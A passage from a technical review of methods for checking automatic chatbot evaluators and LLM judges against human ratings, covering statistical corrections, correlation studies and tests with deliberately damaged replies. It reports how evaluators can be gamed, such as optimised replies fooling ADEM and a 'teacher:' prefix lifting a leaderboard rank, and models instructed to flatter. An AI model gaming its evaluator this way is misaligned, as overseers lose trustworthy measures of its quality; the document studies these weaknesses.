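Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each chatbot or version being compared, and his software's minimum of 15 items applies to these ratings too. With so few ratings, the estimate of the best weight λ is unreliable, and PPI++ can do worse than using the human ratings alone. To reduce this problem, his software re-estimates the weight on many resamples of the rated items and widens the interval to reflect how much the weight varies.

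Thirty human ratings are enough for the method to work, but the result may still be imprecise. If about half of a chatbot's conversations are good, the margin of error with 30 ratings and a fairly good evaluator is about 14 percentage points.

Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If the evaluator matches the human ratings on all 30 conversations, the correction treats it as perfect and leaves its scores unchanged. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per chatbot, one that the evaluator scores too high and one that it scores too low, each by the smallest possible amount. This widens the interval but keeps the estimated bias at zero. Researchers who add invented items should report that they did.

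### How many human ratings an evaluator saves

An evaluator's value to a team can be expressed as the number of additional human ratings that would give the same precision. Putting the best λ into the variance formula for PPI++ gives

Var(H)/n · [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings. Human ratings alone have a variance of Var(H)/n. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from

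n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human ratings, which is called the effective sample size. With 50 ratings among 1,000 conversations and a squared correlation of 0.4, it is 50 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or about 81. With a squared correlation of 0.2 it is 62, and with 0.8 it is 208.

Arawjo considers an evaluator worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, which is a correlation of about 0.63. In his simulations, using such an evaluator had the same effect as increasing the number of human ratings by about half. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, he advises using the human ratings alone.

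To estimate one chatbot's average human rating, researchers need the correlation between evaluator scores and human ratings within that chatbot's own conversations. For the GPT-4 judges in Gao and colleagues' study, this correlation was only 0.31 to 0.39. Its square is 0.10 to 0.15, so even unlimited scores from such a judge would improve the estimate only as much as collecting 11% to 18% more human ratings.

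Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to plan a study. Kim starts from T, the number of human ratings that would be enough without an evaluator. The number needed with one is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/T − ρ²/N)

For a target of 200, a squared correlation of 0.70 and 2,000 evaluator scores, the number of human ratings needed is 0.30 / (0.005 − 0.00035), or 65. Adding evaluator scores cannot reduce this number below T(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, so going from 2,000 scores to 20,000 would save at most five human ratings.

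The team has to estimate the squared correlation in advance, usually from a pilot study. If it plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings will give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. A small pilot makes such errors likely. With 50 rated conversations, an estimate of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.82, so the number of ratings needed could be from about 40 to 100.

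A team can save slightly more by having people rate more of the conversations that the evaluator handles badly. Analysts must then weight the ratings to account for the unequal sampling. One of Kim's examples has 500 conversations of each of two kinds, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 ratings takes 94 ratings, 33 for conversations of the first kind and 61 for the second. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving in her comparisons was 12.9%, when the evaluator was much better at one kind than the other.

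### A limit on the savings

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human ratings by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²). PPI++ approaches this limit as the number of evaluator scores grows.

They then proved that the limit is at most 2 if the evaluator agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the chatbot gives a good reply. For example, if 90% of a chatbot's replies are good, an evaluator that agrees with people on 50% to 90% of replies can at best halve the number of human ratings needed.

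Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 replies are bad and the evaluator makes ten errors. In the best case, it flags all ten bad replies and wrongly flags ten good ones. Only half of its flags are then correct, the squared correlation is 0.44, and the evaluator can multiply the value of the human ratings by at most 1.8. If it instead misses five bad replies and wrongly flags five good ones, the squared correlation is 0.20 and the factor is at most 1.25.

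High agreement with people does not guarantee that an evaluator reduces the number of human ratings needed. If 95% of replies are good, an evaluator that passes a random 95% of them agrees with people about 90% of the time, and its average score is correct. But its labels contain no information about which replies are good, so they can't replace any human ratings.

The proof applies under several conditions:

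- The human ratings are yes-or-no labels. A similar limit of 2 holds for PPI++ when the evaluator gives probabilities instead of labels.
- People rate a simple random sample. Sampling some kinds of reply more heavily may save more.
- The method uses only the labels and scores, not the content of the replies.
- The evaluator is no better at judging replies than the chatbot is at producing good ones.

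The last condition matters most, because judging a conversation can be easier than holding one. A chatbot may often forget what the user said ten turns ago, but an evaluator can easily check the transcript. An evaluator that makes half as many errors as the chatbot could make the human ratings count for up to 4 times as many. Kim's example, in which 65 ratings replace 200, exceeds a factor of 2, so with yes-or-no labels it would require an evaluator that agrees with people more often than the chatbot succeeds.

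Dorner and colleagues also measured the largest possible savings on existing tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The factor stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities raised the factor, to slightly above 2 for one other model. The factor also stayed below 2 in a comparison of chatbot answers with GPT-4 as judge. These models are from 2024 or earlier. Current judges are far better, but so are the chatbots they judge, and the limit depends on the judge's ability relative to the chatbot's.

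### Reusing one chatbot's error rates for another

A team that compares ten chatbots would like to have people rate replies from only one, and then use the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity on those replies to correct its scores for all ten. When two chatbots share the same error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference between them is simply

(y₁ − y₂) / J

where y₁ and y₂ are the shares of their replies that the evaluator passes. If the evaluator actually has different error rates for the two chatbots, y₁ and y₂ may differ for that reason alone, and dividing by J enlarges the false difference.

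Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam with an answer key, so the true result was known. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning for each question. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer and labelled whether it was sufficient to reach the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the correction sample.

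In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimated difference for each judge. A negative difference means the estimate wrongly puts Qwen ahead.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge (95% interval) | Gemma 4 31B as judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
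| Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate samples | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw scores already ranked the wrong model higher, and the correction made its false lead about two to three times as large. Both judges accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives roughly −33. The confidence interval was far from zero because it accounted for sampling error but not for the mistaken assumption that the judge treated both models alike.

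Measuring the error rates separately removed the confident wrong answer, but with a J as low as 0.09 the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ favoured the correct model but overestimated its lead by about 9 or 10 points. Doubling the human labels gave similar estimates with narrower intervals, which no longer included the true difference for either judge. All these results come from one random division of the questions, so the failures are not independent, but they show that PPI++ intervals can also miss the true difference when the judge is this poor.

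PPI++ cannot avoid the problem by reusing one model's sample for another. Fiedler proves that its estimate would then be correct on average only with a weight of 1/J, which makes the method the same as Rogan-Gladen.

He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each chatbot, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. If there is a clear difference, as in biology, the chatbots should not share error rates. But sharing them can still give misleading results when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, Gemma 3 was only 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Qwen significantly ahead, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ with separate samples put the difference in accuracy within a point of zero for both judges.

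Using the same evaluator error rates for several chatbots is meant to reduce the number of human ratings needed, but checking whether this is valid requires human ratings for each chatbot, which cancels much of the reduction. The error rates may also differ between human and chatbot replies, so comparing people with chatbots requires correcting the scores with a sample of human-rated replies from each.

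## Studies correlating evaluators with human ratings

Studies comparing automatic evaluators with human ratings have found anything from close agreement to none, depending on the evaluator, the quality it scores and the raters.

### A brief history, 2016 to 2021

Liu and colleagues tested word-overlap scores in 2016, when researchers widely used them to evaluate chatbots. They collected replies from five systems in casual Twitter exchanges and in technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They then correlated nine automatic scores with people's ratings of the replies.

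On Twitter, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.36, with the highest from a version of BLEU that counts shared words and pairs of words. On Ubuntu, they ranged from -0.14 to 0.12, and none differed significantly from zero. The raters were consistent enough that a good evaluator could have had a far higher correlation with their ratings. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95 on both Twitter and Ubuntu.

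Even the 0.36 correlation partly reflected superficial features. It fell to 0.20 once the researchers removed punctuation and very common words. Length also affected the scores. On the single-word version of BLEU, replies close in length to the reference reply averaged 0.17 and the others 0.10, yet people rated the two groups almost equally (2.66 and 2.57).

Three of the nine scores compare the meanings of words instead of the words themselves. On Ubuntu, one of these gave the best system 0.65 and the worst 0.13, each with a margin of error of 0.003, but its correlation with human ratings of single replies was -0.14. An automatic score can therefore separate chatbots precisely without agreeing with human ratings.

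Researchers next trained scorers on human ratings. ADEM (Lowe et al., 2017) is a neural network that learned to predict people's ratings of replies from Twitter and Ubuntu conversations, but it still needs a reference reply. The main risk of this approach, according to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021), is that a scorer may adapt too closely to the topics and chatbots in its training data. Many later scorers therefore learned from unrated conversations, for example by distinguishing the real next reply from a random one.

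Researchers reported that these newer evaluators matched human ratings better than BLEU did. But they mostly tested the evaluators on different datasets, so the correlations did not show which one was best. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 evaluators, including ADEM and USR, on the same 10 datasets. They examined single replies and whole conversations separately, and also compared results by conversation length, the quality being rated and the type of chatbot.

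Twelve of the 23 evaluators needed no reference reply. Eight were trained at least partly on DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday conversations, or an extension of it. Evaluators trained on the same data may share weaknesses and look better on conversations that resemble it.

### LLM judges compared with people

LLM judges have since become much more common than these scorers. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested AI agents that look up information for a simulated user over three linked requests. An LLM judge decides whether the agent fully met each request and separately scores the conversation for five qualities, including relevance and efficiency.

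In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges and local people rate chatbots' answers to health questions in three Indian languages. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* introduced UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternative replies at each point in a conversation, and five people compared each with the script writer's reply.

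The table compares these three studies with two others. A dash means that the researchers give no such figure beside the result.

| Study and quality judged | Items | Human raters | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, requests met | – | – | kappa 0.68 | – |
| Gholami and colleagues, five qualities | – | – | weighted kappa 0.53 | – |
| *MSI-Bench*, requirements met | 216 responses | 11 crowd workers | kappa 0.63 | kappa 0.56 |
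| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, four labels per response | 320 responses, 100 of them labelled twice | 2 experts | kappa 0.67 | kappa 0.58 |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, similar content | 4,777 turns | 5 per reply | correlation up to 0.40 | kappa 0.33 |
| Hamna and colleagues, four qualities | answers to 810 questions | 23 native speakers | correlation 0.13 | – |

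The kappas and correlations in the table are not comparable with each other.

In ToolTurns, the judge agreed with people moderately well on both tasks, but its two sets of scores ranked the nine agents very differently (Spearman correlation 0.23). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overall quality score but met just 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. Claude Opus 4.8 met the most, at 69.6%. This difference need not be an error by the judge, because an agent that makes a few orderly lookups and writes a fluent answer can score well for efficiency and consistency without giving the user what they asked for. A team must therefore still decide which quality should determine its choice of agent, even when the judge matches people on several.

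Another known limitation of the ToolTurns judge is that it receives only the lookups the agent made for the current request, so it may reject a correct answer that reuses information from an earlier request. All nine agents scored lower on both follow-up requests than on the first. For Opus 4.8, the share of requests met fell from 74.7% on the first to 68.6% on the last. Gholami and colleagues have not established how much of this drop comes from the judge's limitation. Separate kappas for first requests and follow-ups would help to establish this, which a single kappa cannot do.

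*MSI-Bench* found that the judge agreed with individual human raters more than the raters agreed with each other, and concluded that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from one more human rater. However, the raters could see the evidence that the judge had written for its decisions, which may have drawn their labels towards the judge's and raised the kappa of 0.63 between them and the judge. Seeing the same evidence may also have raised agreement between the raters, but probably by less. The comparison would be more convincing if the raters had worked without it.

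### What rater consensus reveals

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* uses four questions to assess each chatbot response to a user who disagreed: whether the chatbot kept its claim, whose authority it relied on, how it treated the user, and what support it gave. On the question about authority, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.78, while the kappa between the two experts was 0.56. The figure for the two experts is imprecise because they rated only 100 responses in common, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.74.

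On the first question, the judge chose the experts' label for only 31 (44.9%) of the 69 responses on which both experts chose the same label, even though the kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 had made it look about as good as a second expert. It matched the first expert on 70.9% of all 320 responses, and so on about 78% of the other 251.

One would expect the opposite, because responses that experts agree on should be the easy ones. So on this question the judge made errors that the experts did not, which the similar kappas had hidden. The main difficulty was deciding how far a chatbot had revised its claim. When the researchers only distinguished responses that kept or softened the claim from those that dropped or replaced it, the judge matched the experts' shared label 85.2% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% on the other questions.

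The UPHELD judges followed the more natural pattern. The table shows how often each judge matched the raters' most common score.

| Agreement among the five raters | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agreed | 38% | 80% |
| All five agreed | 63% | 93% |

A judge with only two possible answers will match people more often by chance, so the two columns do not show which judge is better. Both judges did much better when people were unanimous. But the judge that scored from 1 to 5 still missed more than a third of the unanimous scores, which rater noise can hardly explain.

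For similarity of content, the LLM judges also did worse than a much simpler program. The best judge prompt had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings. The simpler program, which converts the reply and the script writer's reply into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measures how close the lists are, reached 0.58. The task favoured this program because people were rating how similar the two replies were, not how good the reply was.

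### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Hamna and colleagues found much weaker agreement. Native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam wrote 810 health questions, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, based on their own concerns and advice from local health organisations. Three language models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness as "yes", "somewhat" or "no". GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian language model, rated the same answers.

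The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other, but only at about 0.13 with the human ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings was highest for accuracy (0.16) and lowest for helpfulness (0.09). People used more of the scale than the judges, which gave nearly every answer close to the top score and so could hardly distinguish good answers from mediocre ones.

Adding more judges would not solve this. If each judge has a correlation of r with people and s with every other judge, and their scores vary equally, the average of k judges has a correlation with people of

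k·r / √[k + k(k − 1)·s]

With r = 0.13 and s = 0.40, averaging two judges' scores gives a correlation with human ratings of about 0.16. As the number of judges grows, the correlation approaches r/√s, or about 0.21. Averaging removes the errors that differ between judges but keeps those they share. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Noise in the human ratings probably explains part of GPT-4o's low correlation with them. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.20, even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about √0.20, or 0.45, which is still far above the observed 0.13. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might do better in these languages.

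Despite the weak correlation, the judges' average scores put the three models in roughly the same order as people's scores did, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last. When choosing the better of two answers, people and judges again ranked Llama last, but people ranked Qwen3 first and GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. As a judge, Sarvam-M did not favour its own answers and ranked Qwen3 first, as people did.

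LLM judges did much better in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), which compared them with experts and crowd workers. Where the experts substantially agreed, the LLMs matched their judgments more closely than the crowd workers did. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviours and less about subjective qualities, and the LLMs were generally reliable where the experts were. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the study's three models as almost as good as the experts and much better than the non-experts.

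The choice of raters helps explain why the two studies suggest different conclusions. A team that checked an empathy judge only against crowd workers might have found low agreement and blamed the judge, even though its ratings were closer to the experts'. In the health study, Hamna and colleagues recruited raters as people who use chatbots and know local conditions, not as substitutes for experts, and asked them to judge accuracy from general knowledge. The raters' disagreement with a judge is good evidence about whether answers seem clear and useful to such users, but weaker evidence about whether the medical advice is correct.

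### Ratings from real users

In Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, people talked to university teams' chatbots at home. Alexa connected each user to a randomly chosen chatbot without naming it. After the conversation, Alexa asked the user to rate from 1 to 5 stars how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again.

Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, compared several measures with the chatbots' user ratings. The share of incoherent replies correlated with the ratings at -0.88, and median conversation length correlated at 0.81. The number of different topics a chatbot mentioned was almost unrelated to its ratings (0.07). People labelled hundreds of thousands of exchanges to produce the incoherence measure, so it was not automatic.

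The researchers also combined their measures into a single score for each chatbot, which correlated at 0.66 with user ratings. They considered this strong enough for the score to replace user ratings. However, their example of the combined score includes average user ratings among its ten components, so part of the correlation comes from comparing user ratings with themselves.

Predicting how a user would rate a single conversation was harder. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations, using features such as the words, the number of turns and the chatbot's response time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings.

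*Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) returns to the same problem with newer methods. It uses about 13,000 rated conversations with one team's chatbot from the fifth competition, with about 1,300 set aside for the final test. The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with users' ratings on that test.

| Evaluator | Correlation |
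|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small LLM, with instructions only | 0.23 |
| The same LLM after training on user ratings | 0.26 |
| Signs of trouble or interest, plus conversation length | 0.31 |
| Panel of Experts, a trained scorer, after further training on user ratings | 0.33 |
| The last three combined | 0.40 |

Another small LLM detected the signs, which included the user becoming angry or correcting the chatbot, and the conversation going in circles. The combined evaluator's correlation with human ratings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.45, so it is clearly better than chance, but it accounts for only about 16% of the variation in ratings.

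When given only instructions, Qwen mostly gave scores of 2 or 3 and never gave a 5. Conforto-López and colleagues think Qwen may have been comparing this 2023 chatbot with newer, better ones. They did not test any LLM with more than 8 billion parameters, so the table does not show how well today's best models would do.

The correlation of 0.40 may be closer to the achievable limit than it appears. Each conversation has only one rating, from the user who took part. In Venkatesh and colleagues' data, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, and different users agreed little about the chatbots. If a single user's rating had a reliability of 0.30, even a perfect evaluator would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.55. Researchers cannot measure this reliability directly because nobody else had the same conversation.

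The final test also excluded conversations of fewer than five turns. The researchers had noticed that ratings of one- and two-turn conversations tended to be extreme. Excluding short conversations makes the data cleaner, but the test then misses users who gave up almost immediately, whom a company might particularly want to find.

### Why an evaluator agrees

A correlation with human ratings does not show what an evaluator measures. In the Alexa Prize, longer conversations tended to receive better ratings, so a program that only measured duration would have ranked the chatbots fairly well. It would also have given high scores to a chatbot that misunderstood its users and made them repeat themselves. Venkatesh and colleagues checked a random sample of conversations for this problem and judged the effect negligible for those chatbots. However, a chatbot designed to keep people talking could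 still easily get a high score it didn't deserve.

Researchers can check one such explanation at a time with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two sets of scores would agree if some third feature were constant. If a is the evaluator's correlation with human ratings, b is its correlation with reply length, and c is the correlation between length and human ratings, the partial correlation is

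(a − b·c) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

If a is 0.60, b is 0.80 and c is 0.50, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.40) / √(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.38. In this example, much of the original agreement came from the evaluator and the raters both giving higher scores to long replies.

That may not be a fault, because if longer replies were better at answering the question, a good evaluator should also score them higher. The calculation also covers only the features the researchers measured. To find out whether length itself causes higher scores, they would have to lengthen replies without improving them and see whether the scores rise.

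### Whether it will agree on new chatbots

The studies also give some direct evidence of how evaluators perform on unfamiliar conversations. Panel of Experts was trained on five public collections of conversations before Conforto-López and colleagues applied it to the Alexa ratings. Without further training, its correlation with those ratings was about -0.05. After it was trained on some of them, the correlation was 0.29 to 0.31 on other conversations with the same chatbot. The researchers are unsure whether their evaluators would work for a different chatbot.

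UPHELD trained evaluators that combined LLM judges with simpler scores, then tested them on two datasets not used in training: "LLM Arena", which came from people's votes between chatbot answers, and Topical-Chat. The table shows correlations with human ratings of how similar a reply's content was to that of the reference reply.

| Combined evaluator | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
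| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Linear regression (a weighted sum) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The random forest did best of the three on UPHELD, where the correlations come from conversations held back from training, but worst on both other collections. It probably learned patterns specific to UPHELD, which the held-back conversations shared. For similarity of style, its correlation fell even further, from 0.61 on UPHELD to 0.04 on LLM Arena, while the support vector machine's rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

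An LLM judge not trained on ratings can have the same problem. The yes-or-no judge's correlation for style was 0.35 on UPHELD but 0.08 on LLM Arena. Its correlation for content rose from 0.40 on UPHELD to 0.57 on Topical-Chat, so correlations do not always fall on new datasets. But they change by more than you would expect from a single dataset's confidence intervals, which only account for drawing different conversations of the same kind.

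Before using an evaluator on a new chatbot, researchers can test how well it agrees with human ratings on a chatbot it wasn't adjusted for. They set aside all the conversations from one chatbot, rather than a random sample from every chatbot, then adjust the evaluator on the rest and measure its agreement on the chatbot they left out. Repeating this for each chatbot shows how much agreement varies. With four chatbots, however, this gives only four results, and a chatbot released a year later may not resemble any of the four.

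## Tests on conversations with known faults

Correlation studies need many human ratings, which are expensive and noisy. Testers can also check an evaluator by damaging a good conversation and seeing whether the score falls. If they reverse the word order of a sensible reply, the new version is clearly worse, so nobody has to rate it. A short program can produce thousands of such pairs, including ones with faults too rare to find in a random sample.

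Testers can also make changes that should not affect the score, such as padding a reply without improving it.

Testers need scores for the undamaged versions too, because an evaluator that calls everything faulty would catch every planted fault. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, had six LLM judges review AI agents working with simulated patient records. The planted faults included doses ten times too high and skipped laboratory tests. Each judge assessed the faulty run and the correct original separately, and the result was

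Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of correct originals flagged

Δ is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of runs whose fault left the answer unchanged, so Δ was close to zero. A tester who looked only at the faulty runs would have concluded that the judges caught more than half of these faults. When the judges saw the full record of each run, Δ reached 0.75. Similarly, a chatbot evaluator that receives only the latest reply cannot tell whether that reply contradicts an earlier one.

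### Jumbled words and ADEM

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM, the neural network trained to predict people's ratings of replies from 1 to 5. ADEM's scores had correlated significantly with human ratings. The researchers took Twitter conversations in which people had rated the final reply 4 or higher on average, changed these replies in simple ways, and had ADEM score both versions.

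| Reply | Average ADEM score | Scored higher than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Words in random order | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only the nouns | 2.73 | 51% |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 38% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gave nearly every reply a score close to 2.75. ADEM's own paper, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), had noted this tendency and attributed it to the training method, which penalised wrong extreme scores heavily. The narrow range mattered less than ADEM's failure to rank the replies correctly. It scored a reversed reply above the original about half the time, as would be expected by chance, and usually scored "fantastic! how are you?" above the real reply, whatever the conversation was about.

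A chatbot trained to get high ADEM scores could learn to exploit such errors. To see how far this could go, Sai and colleagues searched 470,000 Twitter replies for the ones that ADEM would score highest in each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93 on ADEM, but people who rated 250 of them gave an average of 1.9.

ADEM's correlation with human ratings was measured on replies by people and chatbots, which rarely contain backwards sentences. An evaluator can do moderately well on these replies while ignoring word order. A correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well an evaluator judges replies unlike those in the validation set, and a chatbot trained to score well may start producing such replies.

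The researchers also had people rate 150 replies for some of the changes, to check how a good evaluator should score them. Replies without punctuation averaged 4.83, so removing punctuation should hardly affect an evaluator's score. The researchers had hoped that replies reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs would keep their core meaning, but these averaged only 2.78. A few human ratings can therefore show when a tester is wrong about how an evaluator should score a change.

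### Four kinds of damaged reply

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, measured both correlation with human ratings and resistance to damaged replies. They used 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, with about 20 damaged replies for each. In one conversation, a speaker asks "What did you want to drink?" and the other answers "I was thinking about getting a soda." The researchers damaged such answers in four ways:

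- **Speaker tags:** they put "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front of the answer.
- **Static replies:** they replaced the answer with a fixed phrase, such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?"
- **Ungrammatical replies:** they removed, repeated or reordered words, or removed the punctuation.
- **Repeated context:** they copied the previous message, either in place of the answer or in front of it. In Topical-Chat, where speakers had facts to discuss, they also used a bare fact as the reply.

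They tested UniEval, a fairly small trained scorer that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and LLM judges based on Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each judge had two versions. The direct version used the 1-to-5 score the model wrote. The weighted version averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 5 and 0.3 to a score of 4, the weighted score is 4.7.

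The researchers also tested DialogRPT, a scorer trained on Reddit votes and replies. Its correlation on DailyDialog was almost zero (0.016), so they left it out of the tests with damaged replies.

An evaluator fails on a damaged reply if it scores that reply at least as high as the original. The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings of overall quality, and failure rates, for some of the evaluators on DailyDialog.

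| Evaluator | Correlation | Speaker tags | Static | Ungrammatical | Repeated context | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% | 23% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.49 | 19% | 6% | 6% | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
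| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

The direct version of GPT-4o was closest to the human ratings, but it failed about three times as often as the weighted version. It also did much worse on speaker tags than UniEval, which had the lowest correlation in the table. The weighted versions of Mixtral and GPT-3.5 had the same correlation, but one failed on 19% of speaker tags and the other on 1%.

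Ties explain much of the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. The direct version often gave the original and the damaged reply the same score. The weighted version could pass by scoring the original a hundredth of a point higher. Ties matter if a program uses the scores to choose one of several replies, because it could choose the damaged one, but they matter much less if a team averages scores over hundreds of conversations.

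Some ties may be reasonable. The LLM judges often scored replies the same with and without punctuation, and the people in Sai and colleagues' study hardly minded missing punctuation either.

Results for individual changes give a better idea of what confuses an evaluator. The direct version of GPT-4o failed on only 1% of replies that began with "teacher:", but on 42% with "agent:" and 39% with "user:". Vasselli and colleagues suggest that the judges may have mistaken the tags for real changes of speaker.

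UniEval often gave high scores to replies that merely copied the previous message. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest a cause in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics*, an earlier version of the study. Developers often train relevance scorers to tell the real reply from one taken from another conversation. A scorer can do this by checking how similar the reply is to the preceding messages, which would give a copied message a high score.

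UniEval failed on 76% of the replies with repeated context in DailyDialog but only 4% in Topical-Chat, so testing on Topical-Chat alone would have missed its main weakness. Its training data came from Topical-Chat, where replies are also about three times as long as in DailyDialog.

Such weaknesses can affect real rankings. In a 2023 competition for AI-written teacher replies, one team moved up five places on the leaderboard by adding "teacher:" to every reply. In Vasselli and Watanabe's tests, DialogRPT, one of the competition's evaluators, scored replies with this prefix at least as high as the originals 99% to 100% of the time.

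### Chatbots instructed to show a trait

Testers can also plant a fault in the chatbot and have it produce the conversations. Gupta and colleagues did this to test Bloom, which uses language models to write scenarios, play the user and score the transcripts. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten traits, such as flattery, defending inanimate objects or becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. For each trait, Bloom produced and scored 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction. The team ran the procedure three times and hid the instruction from the model that scored the transcripts.

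Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one on every trait except self-promotion, or nine of the ten. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect. They could not have established this from the scores alone, because a judge that wrongly flagged self-promotion in every conversation would also have given both models high scores.

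The simulated user can also cause a failure to separate two models. In another experiment with some of the traits, the team varied the language model playing the user but kept the same judge. The instructed and ordinary models' average scores for increasing cheerfulness differed by only about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when the other models did.

The nine successes are also limited as evidence, because the team used the same description of each trait to instruct the chatbot and to tell Bloom what to look for. In ordinary use, a chatbot may show a trait in ways that the researcher's description does not cover.

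### Obvious and borderline cases

An evaluator can separate instructed models from ordinary ones and still make many mistakes on borderline conversations. Suppose it counts a trait as present at a score of 7 or more, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the instructed model's conversations all have a true score of 9 and the ordinary model's all have a true score of 2, it will flag about 91% of the instructed model's conversations and almost none of the ordinary model's. But if two chatbots' conversations have true scores of 8 and 6, it will misclassify about a quarter of each chatbot's conversations.

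An evaluator that scores everything 2 points too high would also pass such a test. Bloom is mainly used to compare ordinary chatbots, which may differ from each other far less than a chatbot told to flatter differs from one given no such instruction.

The instruction also isn't enough to determine the right score for any single conversation. For a trait called contextual optimism, Bloom gave 24% of the instructed model's conversations a score of 7 to 9 and 60% a score of 1 to 3. The model may have ignored the instruction in many of the low-scoring conversations, or the judge may have missed the trait. Comparing the two models' overall rates doesn't show which happened.

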